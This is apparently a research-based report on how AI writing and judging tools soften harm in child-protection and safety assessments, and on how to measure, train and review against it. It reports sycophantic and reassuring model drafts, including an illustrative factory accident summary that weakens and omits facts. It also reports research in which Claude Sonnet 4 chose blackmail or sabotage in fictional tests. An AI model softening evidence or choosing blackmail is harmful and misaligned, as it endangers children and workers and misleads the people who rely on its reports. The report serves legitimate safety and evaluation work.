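If an agency knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 96 per cent of sound assessments and 75 per cent of softened ones. If 80 of every 100 assessments are sound, the judge passes 76.8 of those and 15 of the 20 softened ones, for a total of 91.8. A true pass rate of 80 per cent therefore appears as about 92 per cent.

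Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, that works backwards from the observed figure:

> true pass rate = (observed pass rate + share of softened texts rejected − 1) / (share of sound texts passed + share of softened texts rejected − 1)

In this case it gives (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), which is 0.168 / 0.21, or 80 per cent.

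With such a weak judge, the correction is sensitive to small errors. The judge would pass 75 per cent of assessments if all were softened and 96 per cent if all were sound. Because these rates are only 21 points apart, the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost five. An observed rate of 90 per cent instead of 91.8 would lower the corrected figure from 80 to 71 per cent.

The agency also has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled examples. With 100 sound and 100 softened examples, the uncertainty under Lee and colleagues' method is roughly 17 points either way, however many assessments the judge then scores. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,100 examples of each kind. Very small samples can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the correction for one catalogue was based on only three labelled examples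 of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The agency also cannot safely measure the judge's errors on one tool and apply the correction to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction formula, which measures the judge's quality, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, though the judge was the same. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the weaker model above the stronger with high confidence. A judge might find it easier to spot softening in a clumsy tool's reports than in a fluent tool's, and a shared correction would then understate the fluent tool's softening.

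### Finding what is missing

Omissions are especially hard for model judges to find, as Fox and colleagues showed with notes of medical consultations. They corrected the notes against the transcripts, then made 293 copies with one fact removed from each and 202 with one fact added or altered. Eight versions of a judge scored the changed copies and the corrected notes. Ties counted as half, so chance was 50 per cent. The judges scored the changed copy lower than the corrected note 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50 to 63 per cent of the time when one had been removed.

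The judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to examine. When told to check that the note was complete and answer yes or no, the judge flagged about 40 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones. The instruction had mostly made it more willing to flag any note. Repeated votes and automatically rewritten prompts also failed to produce a usable check.

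Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced "Is anything missing?" with a question about each fact. In one method, a model listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another step graded how serious each fact was. A model then checked whether each fact was in the note, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. This method caught 24.6 per cent of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7 per cent of the complete notes. The other method used a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one, with plenty of room to reason. It caught 36.9 per cent, with false alarms on 6.2 per cent, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods did far better than the ordinary judges but still missed most of the omissions.

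Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

Detection also depended on how the system combined those answers. Notes with an omission covered 92.9 per cent of the listed facts on average, only slightly less than the 95.3 per cent for complete notes, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In a smaller test with false alarms held at 2.1 per cent, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6 per cent of the omissions, while flagging notes missing at least one critical fact caught 20.6 per cent. The mean signed error has the same weakness, since leaving Mia's stepfather out of a file with 40 facts changes it by less than 0.1. An agency should therefore also count the files in which the model lost, weakened or reversed at least one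 critical fact.

Neither method worked well when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The first caught none of 57 such cases and the second caught 4. In a child's file, for example, the account of the bruising might leave out the stepfather while a later paragraph mentions what he did. A manager who read only the account of the bruising would not learn that he was involved.

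Results on prepared notes also understated the rate of false alarms. Among 261 notes that commercial AI tools wrote from consultations, the first method flagged 22.4 per cent of those that an earlier check had cleared, and the second flagged 44.2 per cent. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the earlier check could have missed omissions. An agency should still set its cut-offs using its own files.

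In the agency's test, people have already written the list of facts, which removes one source of error. But a fact can be present and still softened. If the question is "Does the assessment mention an injury to Mia's arm?", the answer is yes even if the assessment says only "some marks". The question has to include the detail that matters, as in "Does the assessment state that Mia had four round bruises?" For charitable reframing, the judge would need a question such as "Does the assessment present the mother's decision to keep Mia at home as a concern, as a strength, or as neither?" Fox and colleagues did not test questions of this kind, and when they tried to separate fully recorded facts from partly recorded ones, the results did not hold up on new notes. Until someone shows that a model can score weakened and reversed facts reliably, people should score them.

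## Can models be trained to judge harm neither too mildly nor too harshly?

A developer who trains a model only to stop softening harm may end up with one that exaggerates it. It is better to train the model to estimate accurately how serious a situation is. In Mia's case, the model would estimate the chance that she is suffering serious harm, and the children's service would decide how high that chance must be before it acts. The estimate should depend only on the evidence, but the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is for the service and the courts to judge.

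### Scoring a probability

If full investigations find serious harm in 60 of every 100 cases whose first referral reads like Mia's, an accurate model would report a 0.6 chance of serious harm in such a case. A developer can train for this with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the reported chance with what the investigation found. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the reported chance and the outcome, where harm is 1 and no harm is 0. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

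| Reported chance | Loss if there was harm (60% of cases) | Loss if there was none (40% of cases) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss, and understating the danger by 0.3 costs exactly as much as overstating it by 0.3. For any true chance p and report q:

> expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

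The model can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when the report equals the true chance. The honest report is therefore always the single best one, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a scoring rule with this property as "strictly proper".

Other rewards that look reasonable don't have this property. If the developer gives one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one, the best policy for cases like Mia's is to answer "harm" every time, with no sign of doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects this kind of reward to produce overconfident models. Penalizing the plain difference instead of its square is worse for softening. If the true chance of harm is 0.3 and the model reports q, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when the model reports zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence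 calibration* (2026) objects to two recent rewards for language models because neither is a proper scoring rule. One of them uses the plain difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

A proper scoring rule also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell which cases involve harm. Of the hundred families, twenty have a child in real danger. A model that reports 20 per cent for every family is calibrated, meaning that its percentages match how often harm occurs, but it is useless for deciding whom to visit. Its average Brier loss is 0.16, while a model that reported 100 per cent for those twenty and zero for the rest would have a loss of zero.

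The rule can't correct bad records, though. A model trained on lenient findings will learn to be lenient. Services also rarely investigate families they have already judged safe, so the records will contain few of the cases in which an earlier assessor was wrongly reassuring.

### What each mistake costs

If missing a harmful situation is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a service should act whenever nine times the chance of harm is greater than the chance of no harm. That is true above 10 per cent. The general formula is:

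> threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)

This threshold also causes harm. About nine in ten families with estimates just above 10 per cent are safe, but their children may have to answer a stranger's questions about their parents or undergo a medical examination, and some may live apart from their parents until a court decides. A care worker whom an employer wrongly reports as dangerous can lose a career, and an accused person may face a charge that the evidence doesn't support. These cases also leave staff with less time for children who are in danger.

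How bad a mistake is depends on the action being considered, so the same risk estimate can be compared with a different threshold for each action. Suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless home visit but only twice as bad as needlessly taking a child into care. A visit is then justified when the chance of serious harm is above 10 per cent, and removal when it is above 33 per cent. A family with a 20 per cent chance would get a visit, and the child would stay at home.

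Suppose a developer counted the Brier loss nine times whenever harm was present, to reflect how much more serious it is to miss harm than to raise a false alarm. For a family with a 10 per cent chance of harm, the model would then get its lowest expected loss by reporting 50 per cent. If the service applied its own 10 per cent threshold to these inflated figures, it would allow for the seriousness of missed harm twice and act whenever the true chance was above about 1.2 per cent.

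A second reward can also pull the estimate down. If raters' preference for reassuring reports adds a reward that falls by 0.02 for every 10 points of reported risk, the model's highest-scoring report is 10 points too low, so Mia's 60 per cent becomes 50. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* calculates the size of the opposite distortion, where an extra incentive inflates reports. A developer who adds a scoring rule to ordinary preference training therefore has to check that the two rewards don't conflict.

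### Choosing pairs of texts

Preference training can discourage softening if the developer controls which text in each pair is preferred. For the nurse's note, the developer would prefer "Mia has four round bruises" to "some marks on Mia's arm". But if the developer always prefers the blunt text, the model may learn to be blunt whether or not the evidence supports it. The training set also needs pairs in which a calm, accurate account of a scraped knee is preferred to an alarming one.

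An experiment in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used this kind of balance to train models against sycophancy. Its 1,000 training pairs came from trivia questions. In half of them, the user believed a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it. In the other half, the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, to keep the models from learning to disagree with everyone. Control models were trained on the same prompts with the preferred replies shuffled at random, to reveal any change caused by extra training alone.

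Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured what can happen without that balance. They used four sets of questions to train four small models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted it was wrong. The training made the model less likely to give in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when someone showed it real evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, gave in more often afterwards.

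Training on both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations they still did not both improve. Even before training, all four models were less likely to accept evidence presented as the user's personal opinion than evidence presented as a reference note. A social worker who types "I think Mia has a bleeding disorder" may therefore influence the model less than one who pastes in the doctor's letter. That is sensible if the model is judging reliability, but the experiment used identical evidence in both forms.

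### Synthetic examples and stubborn models

In the best-known training method against sycophancy, Wei and colleagues (2023) generated artificial conversations in which the assistant disagrees with a user's false claim, then trained models to imitate them. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with newer ones on three older models. One test measured how often each model answered correctly when the user's question contained an error. Another used 1,000 questions that the model had first answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer with "I am not sure", and the test measured how often the model accepted it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

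| Method | Correct despite the user's error | Accepted the user's valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on synthetic disagreements | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The model was right 56.7 per cent of the time when users made no misleading claim. Training on synthetic disagreement recovered a little of the accuracy the model lost when users misled it, but it then rejected more than half of users' valid corrections. The other two models trained this way accepted only 35.2 and 27.4 per cent of valid corrections. The models had apparently become more likely to reject users' claims, whether or not the claims were correct.

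SMART, which Beigi and colleagues developed, did better on both measures. It searches through many possible lines of reasoning and rewards both the final answer and each step that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. So reducing sycophancy doesn't have to cause overcorrection. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can. Some of the trade-off in other experiments could therefore come from cutting the model's reasoning short.

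These results concern stubbornness about facts, and none of the experiments measured whether the trained models wrote needlessly critical documents. In a case file, a stubborn model could hurt the family by judging too harshly or the child by judging too mildly. For example, a model that rated Mia's case "high" might keep that rating after a doctor found an innocent cause for the bruises. One that rated it "medium" might keep that rating after the social worker added the mother's remark about hiding Mia until the bruises faded.

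### Rewards based on expert criteria

Developers can also reward a model for meeting criteria that professionals have written down, of which medicine has many. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) used guidelines from American radiologists to train models to decide whether a scan was appropriate for a patient. One reward was for making the correct decision. Another rose with how closely the model's reasoning resembled an expert's, but was zero if the decision was wrong. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) combined rewards for accuracy, interpretability, agreement with guidelines and use of clinical evidence in a model that recommends treatments for liver cancer.

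For protective assessments, the criteria could be the list of facts and severities that a panel prepares for testing. The model would score highest by conveying each fact at its listed severity, and would lose points for overstating or understating it. The model could raise its score by filling every report with warnings if the list contained only dangers, or by describing the bruises too mildly if the list included a vague criterion such as "balanced tone".

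The choice of grader matters as much as the list. Fox and colleagues found that model judges miss most omissions. If a judge gave full marks to thousands of reports that leave out Mia's stepfather, the model being trained would learn that omitting him is acceptable. People would therefore need to grade many of the training examples.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a scoring rule into the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning. They had a Qwen2.5 7B base model answer a question and state its confidence from 0 to 1. The reward was:

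> 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence

The model trained on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to recognise that the evidence was incomplete. A comparison model received a reward only for correct answers. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Discrimination is how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

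| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With the Brier loss added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The scoring rule made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of question, although the average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. With a gap of that size, if the model said it was 80 per cent sure that a child was safe, the real probability could be about 60 per cent.

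Not every proper scoring rule works in this combined reward. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes without limit, and it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. An honest answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. With the Brier loss, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still scores 0.

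This problem disappears if the developer chooses the question and the model only supplies the probability. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) takes this approach. For each patient, the model reads the clinical record available at the time and writes four lines of reasoning, each with a probability, which are rewarded using a logarithmic score based on whether the event later happened. *CURA* (2026) adjusts models that estimate risk from patients' notes, penalising high confidence in cases where the model tends to be wrong. Of the training experiments, these two are the closest to casework, but none trained a model on protective assessments.

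Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary if an expert panel has already labelled every file. *Narrow Decision Models* explains that one common form of reinforcement learning moves a model, on average, in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score, but with added randomness. Reinforcement learning is more useful when an organisation learns only the result of the action it took. For example, a service that sends a case to one team finds out whether that team was the right choice, but not how another team would have done.

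An accurate number doesn't guarantee an accurate report. A model could learn to put Mia's risk at 60 per cent and still write "some marks" in the paragraph above it, because the scoring rule applies only to the number. The developer would also need to train the model on its wording, with balanced pairs or a list of facts.

### Adjusting a model's internal activity

As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations from cases where a model gives in to a user, then subtract the average from cases where it doesn't, to get a "direction" associated with giving in. Activation steering pushes the model's activations away from that direction while it writes, without retraining it.

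Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with this method. The parts of the network involved in giving in to pressure overlapped substantially with those involved in accepting evidence. The directions for the two behaviours also pointed partly the same way, so pushing against one tended to suppress the other. Removing the part that the directions shared made the models more selective on one set of questions, but the gains were modest and varied between models.

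Researchers could try to isolate a direction for leniency by comparing a model's activations on softened and accurate accounts of the same injury. If steering the model away from that direction also made its accounts of scraped knees more alarming, the direction would represent mild language in general, and using it to correct understatement would also cause exaggeration.

### Training the judges

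A reward model that prefers pleasant falsehoods will pass that preference on to any model it trains, so some researchers try to correct the models that judge answers first. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 model judges for 12 biases, including one towards cheerful wording. In their example, one answer states with regret that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while another states that it is "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater. They rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had the appealing feature, then measured the percentage of each judge's correct choices that became wrong. For cheerful wording, this ranged from 3.0 per cent for Kimi K2 to 51.4 per cent for Prometheus, an older judge.

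Researchers trained a judge using answers that GPT-4o had written to be attractive but subtly wrong. They checked that each was worse than the original good answer, and rewarded the judge for choosing the good one. Across all 12 biases, the share of correct choices that flipped to wrong ones fell from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent for a Qwen2.5 7B judge. Ordinary training without these examples lowered it only to 20.7 per cent. The results after training don't show how much the bias towards cheerful wording changed.

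The judge's scores suggest that training overcorrected it. Before training, it chose correctly in 71.8 per cent of the original pairs and 61.4 per cent of the rewritten ones. Afterwards, it scored 72.1 per cent on the original pairs and 77.4 per cent on the rewritten ones. A judge that ignored the added features should score about the same on both, unless the rewriting also made the worse answers easier to spot. This one may have learned to treat an attractive feature as a sign of a bad answer, which works in this test because the worse answer always has it. In a child's file, such a judge might mark down a true and favourable sentence, such as one stating that a mother took her child straight to hospital. Adding test pairs in which the cheerful answer is correct would show whether this happens.

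When Zhou and colleagues trained the judge on as many biased pairs as ordinary pairs, instead of a quarter as many, it became no more resistant to bias, and its agreement with the correct choices on one general test fell from 60.7 to 53.2 per cent.

### From one kind of document to another

A council can't train a model on every form its staff use, so the training has to work on documents the model hasn't seen. Some methods can fail when the input changes slightly. Beigi and colleagues tested one that retrains only the few parts of a model most closely linked to sycophancy. With it, Llama 2 gave correct answers 30.7 per cent of the time after a user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", up from 12.4. When the user said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", it was correct only 15.3 per cent of the time. A version of Llama 2 trained on synthetic disagreements about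 false claims scored 8.2 per cent when users challenged its correct answers, lower than before training.

Research on more serious misbehaviour gives some idea of what kind of training carries over to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

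In the most efficient training examples, which were quite unlike the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. These examples achieved the same improvement as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Training on test-like scenarios had reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving results in the separate audits, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

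The equivalent for casework would be examples in which an experienced practitioner explains the judgment. These might include why a mother who keeps a bruised child at home "until it doesn't show" is a cause for concern, and why a frightening bruise in another case had an innocent explanation. This is an extrapolation, because refusing to blackmail someone is a very different skill from weighing evidence about a family.

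Researchers disagree about how well such training usually generalizes. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results from having AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

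These findings are compatible. The ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could measure each attempt and try again. Leniency in protective assessments has no such test, and a model can pass a new sycophancy benchmark without summarising a child's file. A developer could measure the wider kind of transfer by training a model on child protection files alone, then testing it on hospital accident reports, police summaries and reviews of scientific papers. Each set would need harmless cases as well as serious ones. If the trained model caught more of the serious accidents but also began to blame nurses for harmless ones, the training would have carried over only as a lower threshold for finding harm.

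## What can the professional who signs the assessment do?

A social worker or safety officer can control what a model receives, what it writes and what happens to its draft, even though they can't retrain it. The procedure described here puts a check at each point where softening can enter the document. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, but each step addresses a fault found in real documents or experiments.

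### From the notes to the signature

Suppose a safety officer at a food factory has to report on an accident. Her file contains five items:

> First-aid log, Thursday: "10:40. Slicer 2 took off the tips of two of Dan's fingers. Rang for ambulance 10:55."
>
> Maintenance log, Monday: "Guard on slicer 2 cracked, took it off. New one due Friday."
>
> Dan: "The supervisor told us to run it without the guard or we'd miss the order."
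>
> Supervisor: "I told Dan to keep his fingers clear. I don't remember mentioning the guard."
>
> Training record: Dan passed the slicer course on 2 April.

Softening can begin in the record, because a transcription tool could turn Dan's "told us to run it" into "asked us to try it". The officer should keep any recording until the case is over and replay the passages her conclusion depends on. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) also recommends that practitioners keep taking their own notes and watch for non-verbal cues, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

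Before anyone starts writing, the officer lists the facts and their sources. She goes through the file once for facts that make the accident more serious and again for facts that make it less serious. A model can also make these two passes, with a separate prompt for each, as long as she reads the file herself and the prompt for reassuring facts allows the answer "none". She then gives each fact a weight from +3 (much more serious) to −3 (much less serious).

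| Fact | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Slicer 2 cut off the tips of two of Dan's fingers | First-aid log | +3 |
| The slicer had no guard from Monday | Maintenance log | +3 |
| Dan says the supervisor told staff to run it anyway; the supervisor doesn't remember mentioning the guard | Both statements | +3 if Dan is right |
| The supervisor told Dan to keep his fingers clear | Supervisor's statement | Unclear |
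| Fifteen minutes passed before anyone rang for an ambulance | First-aid log | +1 |
| Dan had passed the slicer course | Training record | −1 |

The supervisor's advice to Dan appeared in both passes. It could be an ordinary safety reminder, or it could mean the supervisor knew the blade was exposed. The officer needs to ask, and the report should leave the question open until she has an answer. The doll in the Victorian court report would probably have appeared on both lists too, and someone would have had to decide where it belonged.

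The officer rates the accident "serious" and writes the rating down, so that a smooth draft can't influence it. Then she asks a model for a professional summary of the file:

> On Thursday Dan injured his hand while using slicer 2, which was awaiting a new guard. He had completed his training, and his supervisor had reminded him to work safely. Colleagues gave first aid and rang for an ambulance. Severity: moderate.

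Every sentence has some basis in the file, so a check for invented statements might find nothing wrong. The list exposes the problems. "Injured his hand" weakens the loss of two fingertips, and "awaiting a new guard" obscures the fact that staff were using the slicer without one. The draft omits the alleged order and the delay, and it turns the supervisor's ambiguous advice into a point in the factory's favour. Only the reassuring fact about Dan's training survives intact. A corrected version reads:

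> On Thursday at 10:40, slicer 2 cut off the tips of two of Dan's fingers. The slicer had been without a guard since Monday, when maintenance staff removed a cracked one. Dan says the supervisor told staff to run the slicer anyway so that they wouldn't miss an order. The supervisor doesn't remember mentioning the guard but recalls telling Dan to keep his fingers clear. It is not yet clear whether the supervisor knew that the guard was missing. Dan had passed the slicer course in April. Staff rang for an ambulance at 10:55. The incident is classed as serious.

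The correction could also go too far. "The supervisor forced Dan to use a machine known to be dangerous" would present Dan's allegation as fact and imply that the supervisor knew of the danger, which nobody has established.

The officer looks in the draft for each fact on the list to catch omissions, then looks for the fact behind each sentence to catch inventions. For each match, she asks whether a stranger reading the sentence would give the fact the same weight she did.

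She should leave style edits until last and compare the text with the list again after each one, because asking for a more professional tone can bring back "injured his hand". Small changes can also build up over repeated rewrites, so she should start every edit from the checked version.

Finally, a colleague who hasn't seen the file reads the report and rates the accident. If the colleague chooses "moderate", either the text is too mild or the officer's rating was too high, and they can use the list to find out which.

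### Instructions to the model

One shortcut is to tell the model to be tougher. In the first version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues tested six remedies on forum posts, half of them written by people the forum had blamed. A sentence asking for "direct advice, even if critical" worked best for most models. The table shows its effect on the six models that it improved on the researchers' main measure. Discrimination is d′, calculated here from the two error rates.

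| Model | Cleared a writer at fault | Blamed a writer not at fault | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 0.4 → 0.3 |

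All six models excused fewer wrongdoers and blamed more innocent people, and none became noticeably better at telling the two groups apart. The instruction had lowered their thresholds for assigning blame. Llama 4 Scout, for example, missed only 8 per cent of the writers at fault but blamed 77 per cent of those who were not. In a children's service, an equivalent change would send investigators to a large number of safe families.

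Lowering the threshold can still help if it was much too high. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 72 to 75 per cent, because it had rarely blamed anyone and the instruction removed more errors than it added. A professional can't tell whether a model's threshold is much too high without testing it on both serious and harmless cases. None of the six remedies improved on the ordinary prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made nearly all the models worse. These models are old, but warning the newer GPT-5.4 about optimism also had little effect.

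Cheng and colleagues also told GPT-4o to avoid each sycophantic behaviour when it answered open-ended requests for advice. Its scores improved, but it often challenged the user's assumptions only superficially. An officer who asks for a "critical" report could likewise get one that adds stern phrases but still describes the missing guard as "awaiting" replacement.

More precise instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty, theert share of scientific paraphrases that altered the certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent, and the share of news-style rewrites that did so fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent. The distortion increased when the models always chose the most probable next word, a setting an organisation might adopt for consistency. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and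 rejecting any that change the certainty, as the officer does with her list.

The wording of a request also affects the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes experiments in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain. Turning the statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. So instead of writing "I'm sure Dan was careless", the officer should ask "What does the file contain about why the slicer had no guard?"

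She can also request two opposing drafts, one arguing that the factory was at fault and the other defending it. Any fact that appears in only one draft is worth checking against the list. The severity of each draft's tone is less informative because it depends largely on the request. GPT-4o's moral scores similarly changed with the point of view it was asked to take. Averaging the two slanted drafts would not produce a sound rating, and the method still needs to be properly tested on case files.

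### Human review

Most safeguards depend on a person reading the draft before signing it. In Victoria, a manager signed a report that contained both descriptions of the doll, and in Cornwall, a social worker apparently left an assistant's comments in her assessments. Both faults were visible in the text, but a reviewer who reads only the draft has little chance of noticing what it omits.

Two cases can't establish how often reviewers fail, and neither can the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers. The interviews do suggest that responsibility for checking is unclear, since Eichler (2026) reports that the social workers disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Without experiments that count the errors reviewers miss, a promise of "human review" offers limited reassurance.

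The order of reading may also matter. Inquiries have found that social workers were slow to revise their first views, so a caseworker who reads a mild summary first may form a mild view of the case and then explain away evidence of harm in the file. Reading the file and writing down a provisional rating before opening the summary would guard against this, though it would use some of the time the summary was meant to save.

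A service could test both problems with 20 drafts that staff have already checked against their files. It would soften a statement in five drafts, exaggerate one in another five, and leave ten unchanged. Half the reviewers would read the file first and half the draft first. The service would count how many of the planted errors each group found and how often each group objected to unchanged drafts, and compare the two groups' risk ratings.

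Checking takes time, but the tools may free up enough of it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that in a pilot in adult social care in Swindon, the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5. A social worker who spent 45 minutes comparing facts with the notes would still finish an hour and three-quarters sooner. However, the average assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. If a question that would have led someone to disclose abuse was never asked because of the shorter conversation, checking the notes could not recover the answer. The pilot's published figures are about time, so they don't show whether the shorter assessments were as good.

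### What the current rules cover

Rules about accuracy catch only some kinds of softening. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of care staff to check that any care plan made with AI is accurate. A reviewer could do this and still approve a softened sentence such as "Dan injured his hand", because it is true.

In November two government departments issued broader guidance for children's and adults' services in England, published as the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities. The government's announcement lists the guidance's key principles as governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The list does not separately mention understated harm, so a council that wants staff to check for it should make that check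 an explicit part of professional oversight.

Expert witnesses have their own guidance, the Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in January. According to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026), it sorts uses of AI into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited, and experts remain responsible for their opinions. The Transparency Project reports that the judge in the Cornwall case discussed this guidance and called the use of Copilot to improve "language and presentation" low-risk. That rating makes sense for spelling, and for confidentiality because Copilot is a closed tool, but a language edit can easily soften evidence of harm, for example by describing severed fingertips as an injured hand.

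Disclosure rules can have a similar gap. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Council originally proposed that experts identify any AI they used, except for administrative purposes such as transcription. But a transcription tool can change the record of what a witness said before the expert begins to write.

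BASW's advice deals more directly with interpretation. Its head of policy and research, Luke Geoghegan, warned that AI misses tone of voice, humour and body language, and said that scrutiny should be "proportionate to the task". If a mother says "Oh, he's a wonderful father" with obvious sarcasm, a summary that records it as praise has reframed a warning as a strength. *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), from the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), also records that suppliers, councils and others in the sector are concerned about "inference". Charitable reframing is one kind of faulty inference, but neither warning gives practitioners a method for finding it.

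### A ban or supervised use

Some English employers prohibited AI during face-to-face work, while others promoted it for home visits, according to Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*.

The case for a ban is strongest where an undetected error could leave someone in danger. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (October 2025) concluded that AI was "not yet reliable in predicting risk and making decisions" in children's and adults' services. Models have improved since then, but a service still needs evidence that its own tool is reliable. A ban can also protect staff. Blackmore (2026), in a presentation on AI in social work, argues that social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their case recordings. The Ada Lovelace study warns that without clearer guidance, social workers may bear too much of the risk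 for errors in AI-generated text. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for a missing fact if their employer gives them no time to open the file.

However, people also soften evidence, and a ban on AI doesn't correct their drafts. It may not stop the use of AI either. In survey figures that Blackmore presents, 24 per cent of respondents had used generative AI without direction from their employer. If they continued in secret after a ban, nobody else would know which documents needed a closer check. Supervised use also has benefits besides speed. The Swindon tool particularly helped colleagues with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English.

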